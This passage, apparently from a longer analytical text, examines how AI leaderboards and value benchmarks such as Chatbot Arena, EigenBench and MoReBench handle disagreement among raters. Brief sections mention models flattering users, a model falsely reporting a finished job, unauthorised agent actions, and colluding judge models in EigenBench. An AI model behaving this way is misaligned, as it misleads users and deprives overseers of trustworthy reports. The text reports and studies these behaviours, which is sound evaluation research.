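Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Using data on toxicity, chatbot safety and other subjective questions, they varied the number of items and the number of raters per item, and checked how reliably a test could distinguish two models. For every dataset, at least one measure gave reliable results with 1,000 ratings or fewer in total, but almost always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the practical advice, which is to add items if the target is the majority's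 verdict and raters if it is the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found cases in which as many as 100 ratings per item made the best use of a fixed budget.

By this standard, LeWiDi's panels for contested value judgments were small. CIFAR-10H, which contains pictures of things such as frogs and trucks, had 51 annotators for each picture, while the 2023 datasets had two to eight for each judgment of hate, sexism, abuse or offence.

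### People who could answer either way

Adding annotators won't show whether they find both answers reasonable if each has to choose one. Suppose all ten annotators believe that a post could reasonably be called offensive or not, and six happen to choose "offensive". The soft label is 0.6, the same as if six were certain that the post was offensive and four were certain that it wasn't. A website might handle these two posts very differently.

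Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking annotators to mark every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose 40 per cent of people label a comment "toxic" when they must pick one answer, and 30 per cent of the others would also accept that label. Then 58 per cent find the label reasonable. A website that hides comments when at least half of its raters find "toxic" a reasonable label would hide this one, but would leave it up if it counted only the forced choices.

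Guerdan and colleagues studied how to choose a language model to replace human raters. The usual method is to pick the model that agrees best with people's forced choices. But a model and a person who consider the same answers reasonable may still pick different ones when forced to choose, which lowers the model's measured agreement. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method selected models that performed up to 31 per cent worse as raters than those selected by the researchers' new method.

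That figure shows how badly the choice can go wrong, rather than what usually happens. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so nobody knew which other answers the human raters would have accepted. The researchers tried a range of assumptions based on how the models behaved, as described in a preprint of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025). They also found that collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items let them correct the rest almost as well as if they had known all the missing answers. Organisers who are starting from scratch can instead add a clearly defined "maybe" option.

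### What to do with a correct prediction

Even with a perfect forecast of how annotators divide, a moderator still has to decide what to do with a post. If six in ten users find it offensive, the moderator must decide whether that is enough to remove it, and whether the people it attacks should have more say than everyone else. People who accept the forecast can still disagree about these questions, because it only describes what users think.

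A soft label also depends on who the annotators are. In ArMIS, a soft label of one third means that one of the three chosen annotators called a tweet sexist. If a second liberal woman had replaced the conservative man, some of the shares would probably have changed and a different system might have won, even though both answer keys would have accurately recorded what their annotators thought.

Perspectivists, who want datasets to preserve annotators' different views instead of merging them, rightly reply that every answer key depends on whom the organisers ask and how much weight each person gets. A single verdict hides those choices, but keeping the individual answers lets other people see them and choose differently. When the three Muslim annotators of HS-Brexit called a tweet hateful and the control group disagreed, the vote was tied, and LeWiDi broke ties at random. A soft label of one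 half represents the split more accurately, but it would be the same if both groups had been divided. With the individual answers, someone who thinks the targets of hate speech should have more say can build a key that gives the targets' answers more weight.

This is a stronger argument for publishing the individual answers than for trusting a ranking based on them. The 2025 ranking gives equal weight to everyone who judged an item, so a system can score well while regularly misjudging the same small minority. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest tested whether systems could predict more answers from people they had already learned about. That is much easier than predicting how new people from the same community would answer.

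## Chatbot Arena: rankings by the votes of whoever turns up

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by the votes of anyone who visits its website. It uses no recruited annotators or answer key. Visitors type in a question and vote for the better of two models' answers. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company called LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026. By then it had more than 5 million monthly users.

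Voters can also declare a tie or choose "both are bad", and they learn the models' names only after voting. They don't have to give a reason for their choice. Someone who asks whether abortion is wrong and votes for one of the answers may be rewarding accuracy, good manners or agreement with their own view, and the ranking counts all of these votes the same way.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model i a strength bᵢ. The chance that i beats j is

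P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bᵢ − bⱼ)))

A program looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. As Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, a tie counts as half a win for each side. Arena then converts the strengths to the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which a difference of 1 in b is about 174 points. If A wins a share p of its votes against B, its lead is therefore

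174 × ln(p / (1 − p))

The method can also compare models that have never been paired in a vote. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, A should beat C about 84 per cent of the time. This works only if all the votes come from similar people asking similar questions.

### When the crowd changes

The formula scores each model without accounting for differences between voters. If 70 per cent of voters always prefer model A to model B and the rest always prefer B, A leads by about 147 points. If different voters then turn up and only 45 per cent of them prefer A, the new votes put A about 35 points behind, though neither model has changed.

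When Arena retires a model, its score can continue to reflect the preferences of earlier voters. Suppose Arena retires A while it is 147 points ahead of B, and an identical model, C, arrives after the voters change and is compared only with B. C will score 35 points below B, and therefore 182 points below A.

Arena's voters have changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of questions in Russian rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. It also reports that Arena had almost stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

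The best evidence suggests that such changes have little effect on the ranking. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged about 17 per cent over the period, and for the same pair it rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than people who arrived in 2023. But when voters did pick a winner, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the beginning. The margin of error allows a drift of perhaps two points, far less than the 25 in the example. An average over many pairs could still hide shifts in opposite directions.

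The same votes show that an absolute rating would have missed much of the models' improvement. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often as before, 20.6 per cent of the time, up from 19.4 per cent, because their standards had risen as the models improved.

Arena's public records identify voters only by a code derived from an internet address, so they can't show whether, say, religious and secular voters would rank the models differently. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded their backgrounds. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community.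 Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers told the models to use at most 50 words so that long answers wouldn't have an advantage.

The order of the models depended partly on who was asked, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers need to choose carefully whose feedback they use. But small shifts in rank may be due to chance, because the 8,011 conversations provide at most about 1,500 opening scores per model, and a group making up a tenth of the participants would supply only about 150 of those. The earlier survey of participants gives clearer evidence of disagreement. They largely agreed that qualities such as factual accuracy and fluency matter, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, but their ratings of the importance of a model's alignment with their values averaged 54 and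 ranged widely. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) objects that a single ranking for everyone assumes that users have the same preferences.

### Llama 4 and the best of many variants

Before Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it entered one called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in Arena. This was not the version it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the contested battles and added the public version to the site.

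Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena in the month before the release, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. Companies could see the private scores and publish only the one they liked best. This gives them an advantage even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one, as with repeated entries on ImageNet.

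If k equal variants each have a score with standard error σ, the best score will on average be too high by

cₖσ

where cₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For two variants c is 0.56, for ten it is 1.54 and for 27 it is about 2.0. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten looks about 15 points better than it is, and the best of 27 about 20. A model needs roughly 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents to bring its standard error down to 10 points, and Arena may list a model after 1,000.

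As a test, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company can benefit from this noise by publishing the higher of two such scores.

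The two sides also disagree about how large the advantage is. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The simple formula gives about 14 here, so Arena's estimate is believable. If the variants really differ, any further gain comes from finding the one Arena's voters like best, and isn't an error in the score.

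Arena added that the luck disappears as new votes come in. If a variant looked 15 points too good after 1,200 votes, another 1,200 would cut the error to about 7.5 points, and 10,800 new votes would cut it to about 1.5. But new votes can't correct for a variant that won by suiting the crowd's tastes, since the same crowd will keep preferring it. Kaggle's private test data had the same limitation, because the people who labelled it had also labelled the public data.

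### Who gets the data

A company that runs its own model can also see the questions visitors put to it, so more battles give the company more practice material. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received 29.7 per cent. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34 per cent of battles. The highest figure for any model from Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3 per cent.

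"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much Arena data help by training a small model three times, with none, 30 per cent and 70 per cent of its examples taken from Arena battles. Each version's answers were compared with those of a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. The small model won 23.5 per cent of the comparisons without Arena data, 42.7 per cent with the 30 per cent share and 49.9 per cent with the 70 per cent share. Its scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, were slightly lower with Arena data.

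Arena objected that a language model rather than people had judged the ArenaHard answers. ArenaHard rankings have had a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's in the past, but by Goodhart's law the two may diverge for a model trained on this kind of question. The MMLU result is also only weak evidence that the gain was useless, because training on conversations might make a model more helpful without improving its exam results. The experiment does show that a company with Arena's data could prepare a model for Arena's questions much better than a company without it.

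Arena denies favouring large companies. It points out that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that it had tested nine unreleased models in 2025 for Cohere, where several of the critics worked. Singh and colleagues disclose that Cohere has its own models on the leaderboard. They found no private tests by academic laboratories, and suspect that only some developers knew how much testing Arena would allow. A small laboratory is also unlikely to have 27 variants to test, even if the rules permit it.

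### The rules now

Arena has since changed a good deal, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2025 it strengthened its filter for repeated questions, which then removed about 10 per cent of votes. It also gave more weight to battles between models that had appeared less often. That September it began discarding votes from people with abnormal voting patterns. It also began marking scores as "preliminary" for models tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes came in.

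Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score published before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. But companies may still test several variants in private, as far as Arena's capacity allows, and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a firm limit, such as three variants at a time, but the rules include neither.

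Arena makes its money by selling evaluations, and its customers include companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. These sales give Arena a reason to avoid rules that its largest customers would dislike, but they are not evidence that it favours its customers. Outsiders can check part of the ranking with the code and data Arena publishes.

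### How two votes can change the winner

Even honest votes may not settle which model ranks first. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model in Arena's published data, and found that two were enough, or 0.003 per cent of the votes.

They searched for the most damaging votes to remove, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose A has beaten B in 501 of 1,000 votes. Removing three of A's wins puts B ahead, but the two were almost tied already, and removing three votes at random would usually leave A ahead. The finding shows that first place can rest on a lead too small to mean anything, not that the whole table is unreliable. Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's exact rank, which presents such a lead more accurately.

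Huang and colleagues found that the rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test, were much harder to change than Arena's. They suggest this is because MT-bench uses expert judges and carefully written questions, though wider gaps between the models would have the same effect. They also cite work in which a few hundred planted votes changed Arena's top ranks. That is a more practical worry, because anyone can vote and first place brings a lot of publicity.

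### Length, layout and flattery

Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. If a wordy model wins 60 per cent of its battles against an otherwise equal but terse one, it gains about 70 points from style alone. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, introduced a correction for length and for the number of headings, bold passages and lists. In a version with one feature, the chance that i beats j becomes

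1 / (1 + exp(−(bᵢ − bⱼ + g(xᵢ − xⱼ))))

where x measures the feature in each answer, for example its length, and g is how strongly voters respond to it. The program estimates g from the votes along with the strengths, so that b no longer includes the average effect of length.

According to Arena, the correction moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model substantially. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

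Correcting the ranking for style doesn't necessarily make it the true one. A longer answer may win because it is padded or because it covers something the shorter one left out, and the formula can't fully separate the two. Some people also want headings and lists. By removing their effect, the organisers decide that this preference shouldn't count. That judgment is defensible, but the voters didn't make it. Style also influences votes differently across tasks, which is why Arena left the correction off by default in August 2025 for models that search the web.

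Flattery is harder to correct for, because a program can't count it the way it counts bold passages. Someone who asks for an opinion on their own poem or business plan also judges the reply, and may well prefer praise to an accurate list of faults. The retired analysts at TREC also judged answers to their own questions, but nobody had written the documents they read to please them. A company that selects its model variants by Arena votes may therefore unintentionally end up with a more flattering model.

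Models differ in how readily they go along with a user. In BullshitBench, a test described by Arena, more than 80 models received questions based on nonsensical premises. Individual models clearly objected to between 2 and 91 per cent of the questions. The test doesn't measure which kind of model wins more votes, and a visitor who knows that a premise is nonsense may reward the objection. The risk that votes reward agreement is greater when the visitor believes the premise.

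Voters also can't penalise a failure they don't notice, such as a model falsely reporting that it has finished a job. For models that carry out tasks, Arena has begun to rank them by their conduct as well as by votes. Its Alignment Index, added in October 2026, checks records of real sessions for unauthorised actions, false attributions and false reports of success. This brings back some of the difficulties of a fixed standard, because Arena has to define each failure. When Arena redefined a related measure of how reliably models use a computer's command line that month, many models changed rank.

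### Why people still use it

Arena's main advantage over SWE-bench Verified is that it has no published answers to memorise. Visitors bring new questions every day, though some repeat earlier ones, and the test can get harder as models improve. In the sample that Singh and colleagues collected, about a fifth of the questions were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. Even so, a developer can't know in advance exactly what voters will ask, or look up which answer they will prefer.

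The format also tests whether people like a model's answers to the things they actually ask, which exam questions leave out. Arena's close agreement with ArenaHard adds little independent support, since ArenaHard's questions came from Arena. The stable results for unchanged pairs are better evidence that the votes reflect more than passing fashion. Even Singh and colleagues say in their conference slides that large-scale evaluation by users, "done right", can provide a valuable signal.

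For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they use such rankings. All eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough aids, for instance to narrow down which models to try. Seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes to those based on fixed tests, partly because they found a vote easier to understand than a score of 68 per cent on MMLU.

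The interviews can't show how common these views are, because they covered only eight people, recruited through one Canadian university and the interviewees' own contacts. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, so their preference for voting may have been a first reaction to the examples they saw in the interview. But using Arena to draw up a shortlist is sensible given the other evidence, because luck or picking the best of ten variants could easily produce a lead of five points but is very unlikely to produce one of 150.

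Four of the eight also wanted to know who the voters were. Arena's *FAQ* describes them as "a diverse global community" that includes AI enthusiasts, students and everyday users, but gives no breakdown by age, country or politics.

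## MoReBench, EigenBench and the AI Christian Benchmark: rankings that state their standard

Chatbot Arena's voters don't have to say what they are rewarding, but three newer benchmarks use standards written down before scoring starts. The AI Christian Benchmark grades chatbots' answers by a religious standard. EigenBench takes any written list of principles and has language models judge how well other models' answers fit it. MoReBench scores a model's reasoning about moral dilemmas against criteria that philosophers wrote for each dilemma. A reader who rejects one of these standards can still see what its ranking means. Writing a standard down doesn't end the disagreement about values, though, and each benchmark handles that disagreement in a different part of its design.

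### Seven questions about Christianity

The Gospel Coalition, an American network of evangelical churches, published the first AI Christian Benchmark in 2025. The Coalition asked seven AI services seven religious questions that people had often typed into Google, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Does God exist?". According to the *AI Christian Benchmark*, seven scholars edited a marking scheme for each question and graded the answers by hand. A score of 65 out of 100 means broad agreement with the Nicene Creed, the ancient statement of belief that Catholic, Orthodox and most Protestant churches share. A score of 80 means the answer also reflects the Coalition's own founding documents and the historic Protestant confessions, so an excellent summary of Catholic teaching would presumably score between the two.

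*AI Christian Benchmark* (Graham, 2025) gives overall scores of 64 for both DeepSeek R1 and the search service Perplexity, 61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 59 for GPT-4o, 52 for Grok 4, 50 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 40 for a Llama model from Meta. The two leaders fell just short of the mark for the Nicene Creed, although the Coalition describes their answers as broadly consistent with it.

An accurate answer could still score low. When asked who Jesus is, GPT-4o gave the Christian view, then the Islamic one, then those of historians and others. The Coalition calls this the "all sides" approach and counts it as a weakness, even where the Christian part is accurate. Only "What is the gospel?", the question most clearly tied to a single religion, had an average score above 57. Someone who asks whether God exists has not asked for a Christian answer. The Coalition deliberately left the creed out of its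 questions. It says that every service can give a perfect answer if told which creed to follow, and it wanted to know what ordinary users get when they don't specify one.

Graham attributes the wide spread of scores to alignment, the training that companies use to shape a model's behaviour, and argues that no other theory can account for it. That claim is too strong, because other differences between the systems could have affected the scores. Perplexity draws on web search and on other companies' models, the DeepSeek model was a small one, and the Llama model's answers were about a third as long as the others'.

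The summary labels also differ between accounts of the same test. Graham counted three services that led readers away from Christianity and two that gave all sides. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026), a set of slides on the test, counts two that led readers away and three that gave all sides.

### What changes when the question names Christianity

The second edition, in October 2026, covered 46 models and added scores for ethics, Bible knowledge and behaviour that encourages emotional attachment. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026*, the French version, describe asking ethical questions with and without the words "in Christianity". For example, they asked whether adultery is wrong if your spouse fully agrees to it, and whether it is wrong *in Christianity*. Across all the models, the average ethics score was 2.3 out of 5 without those words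 and 3.9 with them.

The extra words turn a contested question into a nearly factual one. People who disagree about adultery can still agree on what most churches teach about it, so any developer might want to fix a low score on the second form. A low score on the first is a fault only if a chatbot ought to give Christian answers to people who haven't asked for them. Graham and Noble don't expect that of secular companies, and are mainly interested in the gap between the two scores. But the second form isn't entirely factual, because Christians disagree among themselves. Churches are divided on sexual ethics, for example, and one of the report's main findings is that the models of Silicon Valley companies depart sharply from Christian sexual ethics.

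A Chinese model ranked first on theology in 2025, but by 2026 Chinese models no longer outscored those from Silicon Valley. This change is hard to interpret because the first ranking included one DeepSeek model, which led Gemini by three points, and the second had more than six times as many entrants.

Gloo, a technology company that works with churches, offers a cleaner comparison because it scored the same models twice on each of two standards. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Insights Report* describes a general standard of human well-being and a Christian one that rewards biblical grounding and theological coherence. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) lists five models tested in both December and June. In December, they scored 13 to 18 points lower on the Christian standard, but their order hardly changed. OpenAI's two models and Qwen 3 235B scored 83 or 84 on the general standard and 68 to 70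 on the Christian one, while Anthropic's two scored 78 or 79 and 61 or 62. Two standards with quite different demands can therefore rank models in much the same way, perhaps because both reward full and relevant answers.

The order within the leading group was less steady. Qwen led by two points on the Christian standard in December, but by June it had lost five points and fallen behind GPT OSS 120B. Gloo also reports that models scored lowest on questions of faith, averaging 48. Most models replaced Christian terms with more general ones, such as "higher power" for God, unless the prompt stressed Christianity.

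Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that another group of researchers, from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities, began by asking 1,125 American adults whether they expected religion to come up in answers to various ethical and personal questions. The researchers argue that a model should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. By this standard, mentioning religion can be a mistake, as can omitting it.

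### Models that judge one another

In EigenBench, anyone can supply the standard, which Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) call a constitution. They wrote three with the help of language models. One describes universal kindness. Another describes conservatism and is based on ten principles by the American writer Russell Kirk. The third describes deep ecology, a philosophy that values nature for its own sake and not only for its use to people.

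Eight models answered 1,000 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit without seeing the constitution. For each comparison, one of the models acted as judge. It read the constitution and two answers, commented on each answer separately, and picked the one that fitted the constitution better or declared a tie. Judges compared every pair in both orders, and if a judge's two verdicts conflicted, Chang and colleagues recorded a tie. They collected about 30,000 comparisons for each constitution.

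A relative of Arena's Bradley-Terry model then estimates how much each judge i trusts each model j. This trust, Tᵢⱼ, is roughly the chance that i would pick j's answer as the best of all, so each judge's figures add up to 1. The simplest way to get a final score would be to average over the judges. Chang and colleagues instead use EigenTrust, a method invented for rating the members of file-sharing networks, in which a judge's opinion counts in proportion to the judge's own score:

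tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢTᵢⱼ

The definition is circular, since the scores depend on the scores, but it has a unique solution. A program starts by giving every judge equal weight, works out the scores, uses them as the new weights, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here is an invented example with three models:

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 20% |
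| C | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Plain average | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| After EigenTrust | 38% | 22% | 40% |

Model C ranks first, although both other judges rate A much higher. C assigns a large share of its trust to itself, and the more weight its ratings carry, the higher its score becomes. The effect was probably much smaller in the real data. On kindness, the top model received about 17 per cent of the trust and the bottom one about 9 per cent, so no judge's ratings had more than about twice the weight of another's.

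The argument for weighting judges this way is that a model that fits the constitution better should also judge other models better. Chang and colleagues think this is likely for kindness but less so for plain speaking, since someone can recognise a blunt answer without being blunt. They also tested collusion by adding copies of a model instructed to put the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer answers that contained it. The copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew, and Chang and colleagues expect that colluders that followed the instructions more reliably would dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

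Judges can also disagree about what a written constitution means. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku played 20 historical figures who judged one another by the same text on kindness. The judges differed systematically, along a spectrum from secular figures such as Lenin and the physicist Richard Feynman to Pope Francis. EigenBench records these differences but merges them into a single final score.

Chang and colleagues combined five models with five sets of instructions, such as to be empathetic or to follow Taoism, and found that the instructions accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in kindness scores and the models for 21 per cent. Companies usually add their own instructions when they build a product on a model, so a ranking of models without those instructions may be a poor guide to how kind the product will be.

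### Seven people and a science exam

Chang and colleagues asked seven people, some of them members of the research team, to judge the same eight models on kindness, using about 50 questions each. From their choices, the researchers estimated how each person would divide their trust among the models, then added up the differences between two judges to measure the distance between them. The average distance was 0.313 both between two people and between a person and a model. The researchers conclude that models can approximate human judgments about as closely as people approximate each other.

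The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the average for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those seven zeros, the average rises to 0.37, so the people were further from one another than from the models. Random error may explain part of this, because each person judged few questions. A distance of 0.31 is also large here, since the final kindness scores are only about 0.19 from a table in which all eight models tie. Two judges 0.31 apart could easily rank the models differently.

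The second check used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the key. Their ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.77 with the true one, so 12 of the 105 pairs of models were in the wrong order. Eleven of those 12 pairs were among the nine best models, where almost a third of the pairs were reversed. The method was good at separating strong models from weak ones but much less good at ordering the strong ones.

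Chang and colleagues see the GPQA result as strong support for using EigenBench where no correct answer exists. But the method works without an answer key on GPQA because models that know some physics tend to find the same right answer, and therefore agree. On contested questions, models may agree because they learned from similar text or because their developers had similar tastes. We can't tell from the GPQA result whether such a consensus is worth following.

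The rankings changed little when the constitution's wording changed. Five models each wrote their own version of the conservative constitution, and scores typically moved by no more than 16 Elo points. Changing the questions had more effect. On the AskReddit questions, Grok 4 ranked fourth of five models for kindness, 62 points behind Claude Sonnet 4. On opening messages from real chatbot conversations, Grok 4 ranked second, 99 points ahead of Claude.

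### Criteria written by philosophers

*MoReBench* (2025) scores how a model reasons, rather than what it decides, on 1,000 dilemmas where several conclusions are defensible. ETHICS, by contrast, kept only cases with a clear answer. In about 59 per cent of MoReBench's dilemmas, the model advises a person, for instance on whether to force down an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked. In the rest, it has to act by itself, as when a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

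For MoReBench, 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, between 20 and 49 for each dilemma, and a second specialist reviewed each list. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention a particular person's interests, or to explain how two considerations bear on each other. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important). If a dilemma had only three criteria, weighted +3, +2 and −3, a model that met the first, missed the second and avoided the third would score 6 of the 8 available points, or 75 per cent.

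A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether the reasoning meets each criterion. In a trial, it agreed with human graders nearly as well as a much larger model that cost 80 times as much. It is also one of the 14 models ranked, but it came last for avoiding harmful outcomes, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers.

In *MoReBench*, an account from the company Scale AI, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) conclude that models have learned to follow safety rules without learning to reason well. On average, the models met 81 per cent of the criteria about harmless outcomes but only 48 per cent of those about logical reasoning, which measure how well a model weighs competing considerations. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 41.5 per cent, which doesn't match its own table.) In one dilemma, students rely too much on an AI chess tutor, but cutting back its help might hurt them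 in an upcoming tournament. GPT-5-mini weighed the two concerns against each other, while Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the harm to learning but left it out of its conclusion. The gap between 81 and 48 may overstate the problem, however, because a model can satisfy a negatively weighted criterion just by leaving something out.

To check that the criteria don't favour one conclusion, the researchers had experts write good arguments for both sides of 30 dilemmas. One group argued for a randomly chosen side of each dilemma, and a second group argued for the opposite side. The groups' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, did not differ significantly. But the averages would have been similar even if every list of criteria had strongly favoured one side, because the random assignment would have split the favoured arguments about evenly between the groups. A better test would compare the two arguments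 within each dilemma.

The scores of about 0.5 show that experts who were trying to write well missed much of what other experts had listed as important. The essays were about 500 words, which explains some of this, but the scores also suggest that another specialist would have written a different list. Disagreement about which conclusion is right has become disagreement about which considerations matter and how much. About 83 per cent of the specialists lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Handoko and colleagues recommend similar studies in other cultures.

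The rankings also depend on the scoring rule. On the ordinary score, the smallest model in a family often beat the largest, perhaps because smaller models spell out more of their steps. The alternative score divides a model's ordinary score by the average length of its reasoning in thousands of characters. A model that scores 60 in 3,000 characters gets 20, while one that scores 40 in 1,000 characters keeps its 40. Under this rule, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

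*MoReBench* also reports that its scores barely correlated (−0.25 to 0.22) with those on Chatbot Arena or on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. ETHICS scores, by contrast, closely followed general ability. Handoko and colleagues take this to mean that moral reasoning is a distinct skill. With 14 models, though, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The main scores are also based on the reasoning a model produces before its answer, and companies such as OpenAI release only a summary of it. A strong model with a terse summary would score badly on MoReBench even if it did well on the other tests. Scores for reasoning and for final answers correlated at only 0.21 on the ordinary measure.

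### The same models in different orders

Claude Sonnet 4 appears in all three benchmarks, and each also includes at least one version of Google's Gemini 2.5.

| Standard | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Christian Benchmark, theology | 50 | 61 (Flash) |
| EigenBench, kindness | 1530 | 1551 (Pro) |
| EigenBench, conservatism | 1520 | 1505 (Pro) |
| EigenBench, deep ecology | 1482 | 1530 (Pro) |
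| MoReBench, logical reasoning | 51% | 33% (Flash), 27% (Pro) |

Claude also beat both versions of Gemini on MoReBench's other four measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the kindest of the eight models according to EigenBench, came last of 14 on two of MoReBench's five. The benchmarks used different questions and graded different kinds of text, so the standards alone may not explain the reversals. EigenBench allows a fairer comparison, because its three constitutions applied to the same models. Three of those models finished in these orders:

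| Constitution | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | GPT-4.1 (1489) | Grok 4 (1484) | Llama 4 Maverick (1435) |
| Conservatism | Grok 4 (1529) | Llama 4 Maverick (1514) | GPT-4.1 (1505) |
| Deep ecology | Llama 4 Maverick (1472) | GPT-4.1 (1450) | Grok 4 (1426) |

Suppose someone tries to build an overall ranking by counting each constitution's ranking as one vote. GPT-4.1 beats Grok 4 by two votes to one, Grok 4 beats Llama 4 Maverick by two to one, and Llama 4 Maverick beats GPT-4.1 by two to one. The majority vote therefore gives no consistent ranking of the three models, even though each constitution's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem, called a majority cycle, in the eighteenth century.

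The cycle depends on GPT-4.1's five-point lead over Grok 4 on kindness, which is too small to rely on. If Grok 4 were actually kinder, it would beat the other models in the cycle. Cycles also don't always affect first place. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats each of the other seven models under at least two of the three constitutions, so it wins by majority. But a conservative would have little reason to accept that result, since Gemini tied for fifth on conservatism.

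Switching to another voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. If the three models get points for their places, they tie, because each has a first, a second and a third. Adding Claude Sonnet 4, which comes first on kindness and deep ecology and second on conservatism, breaks the tie. The places of the original three then add up to 8 for Grok 4 and 9 for each of the others, so Grok 4 leads them, although each constitution still ranks those three in the same order.

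The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for combining rankings has some such defect. When there are at least three models and at least two standards, no rule can satisfy all four of these conditions. The rule produces an overall ranking whatever orders the standards give. If every standard puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too. The overall order of two models depends only on how the standards order those two. No single standard always determines the overall ranking.

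The theorem doesn't apply to averaging scores instead of places, because scores show how large each lead is. But an equal-weight average counts a point of kindness the same as a point of conservatism. On that average, GPT-4.1 scores 1481, Grok 4 1480 and Llama 4 Maverick 1474. If conservatism counts double, Grok 4 leads by about five points. Someone has to choose the weights, which is another value judgment.

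Hardt's finding that weak entrants can reorder the leaders of a multi-task benchmark comes from a 2024 paper with Guanhua Zhang, *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. The paper treats the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. An organiser can get a stable ranking by combining standards that mostly agree, as Gloo's two do, but the extra standards then add little. Combining kindness, conservatism and deep ecology covers more of what people care about but makes the overall ranking less stable.

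### Does a stated standard avoid the moral question?

One could object that these rankings leave out what people most want to know. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child wants one that gives good advice, and a score of 64 by the Gospel Coalition's standard helps only if the parent already accepts that standard. The organisers can defend any result by saying they measured what they promised to measure.

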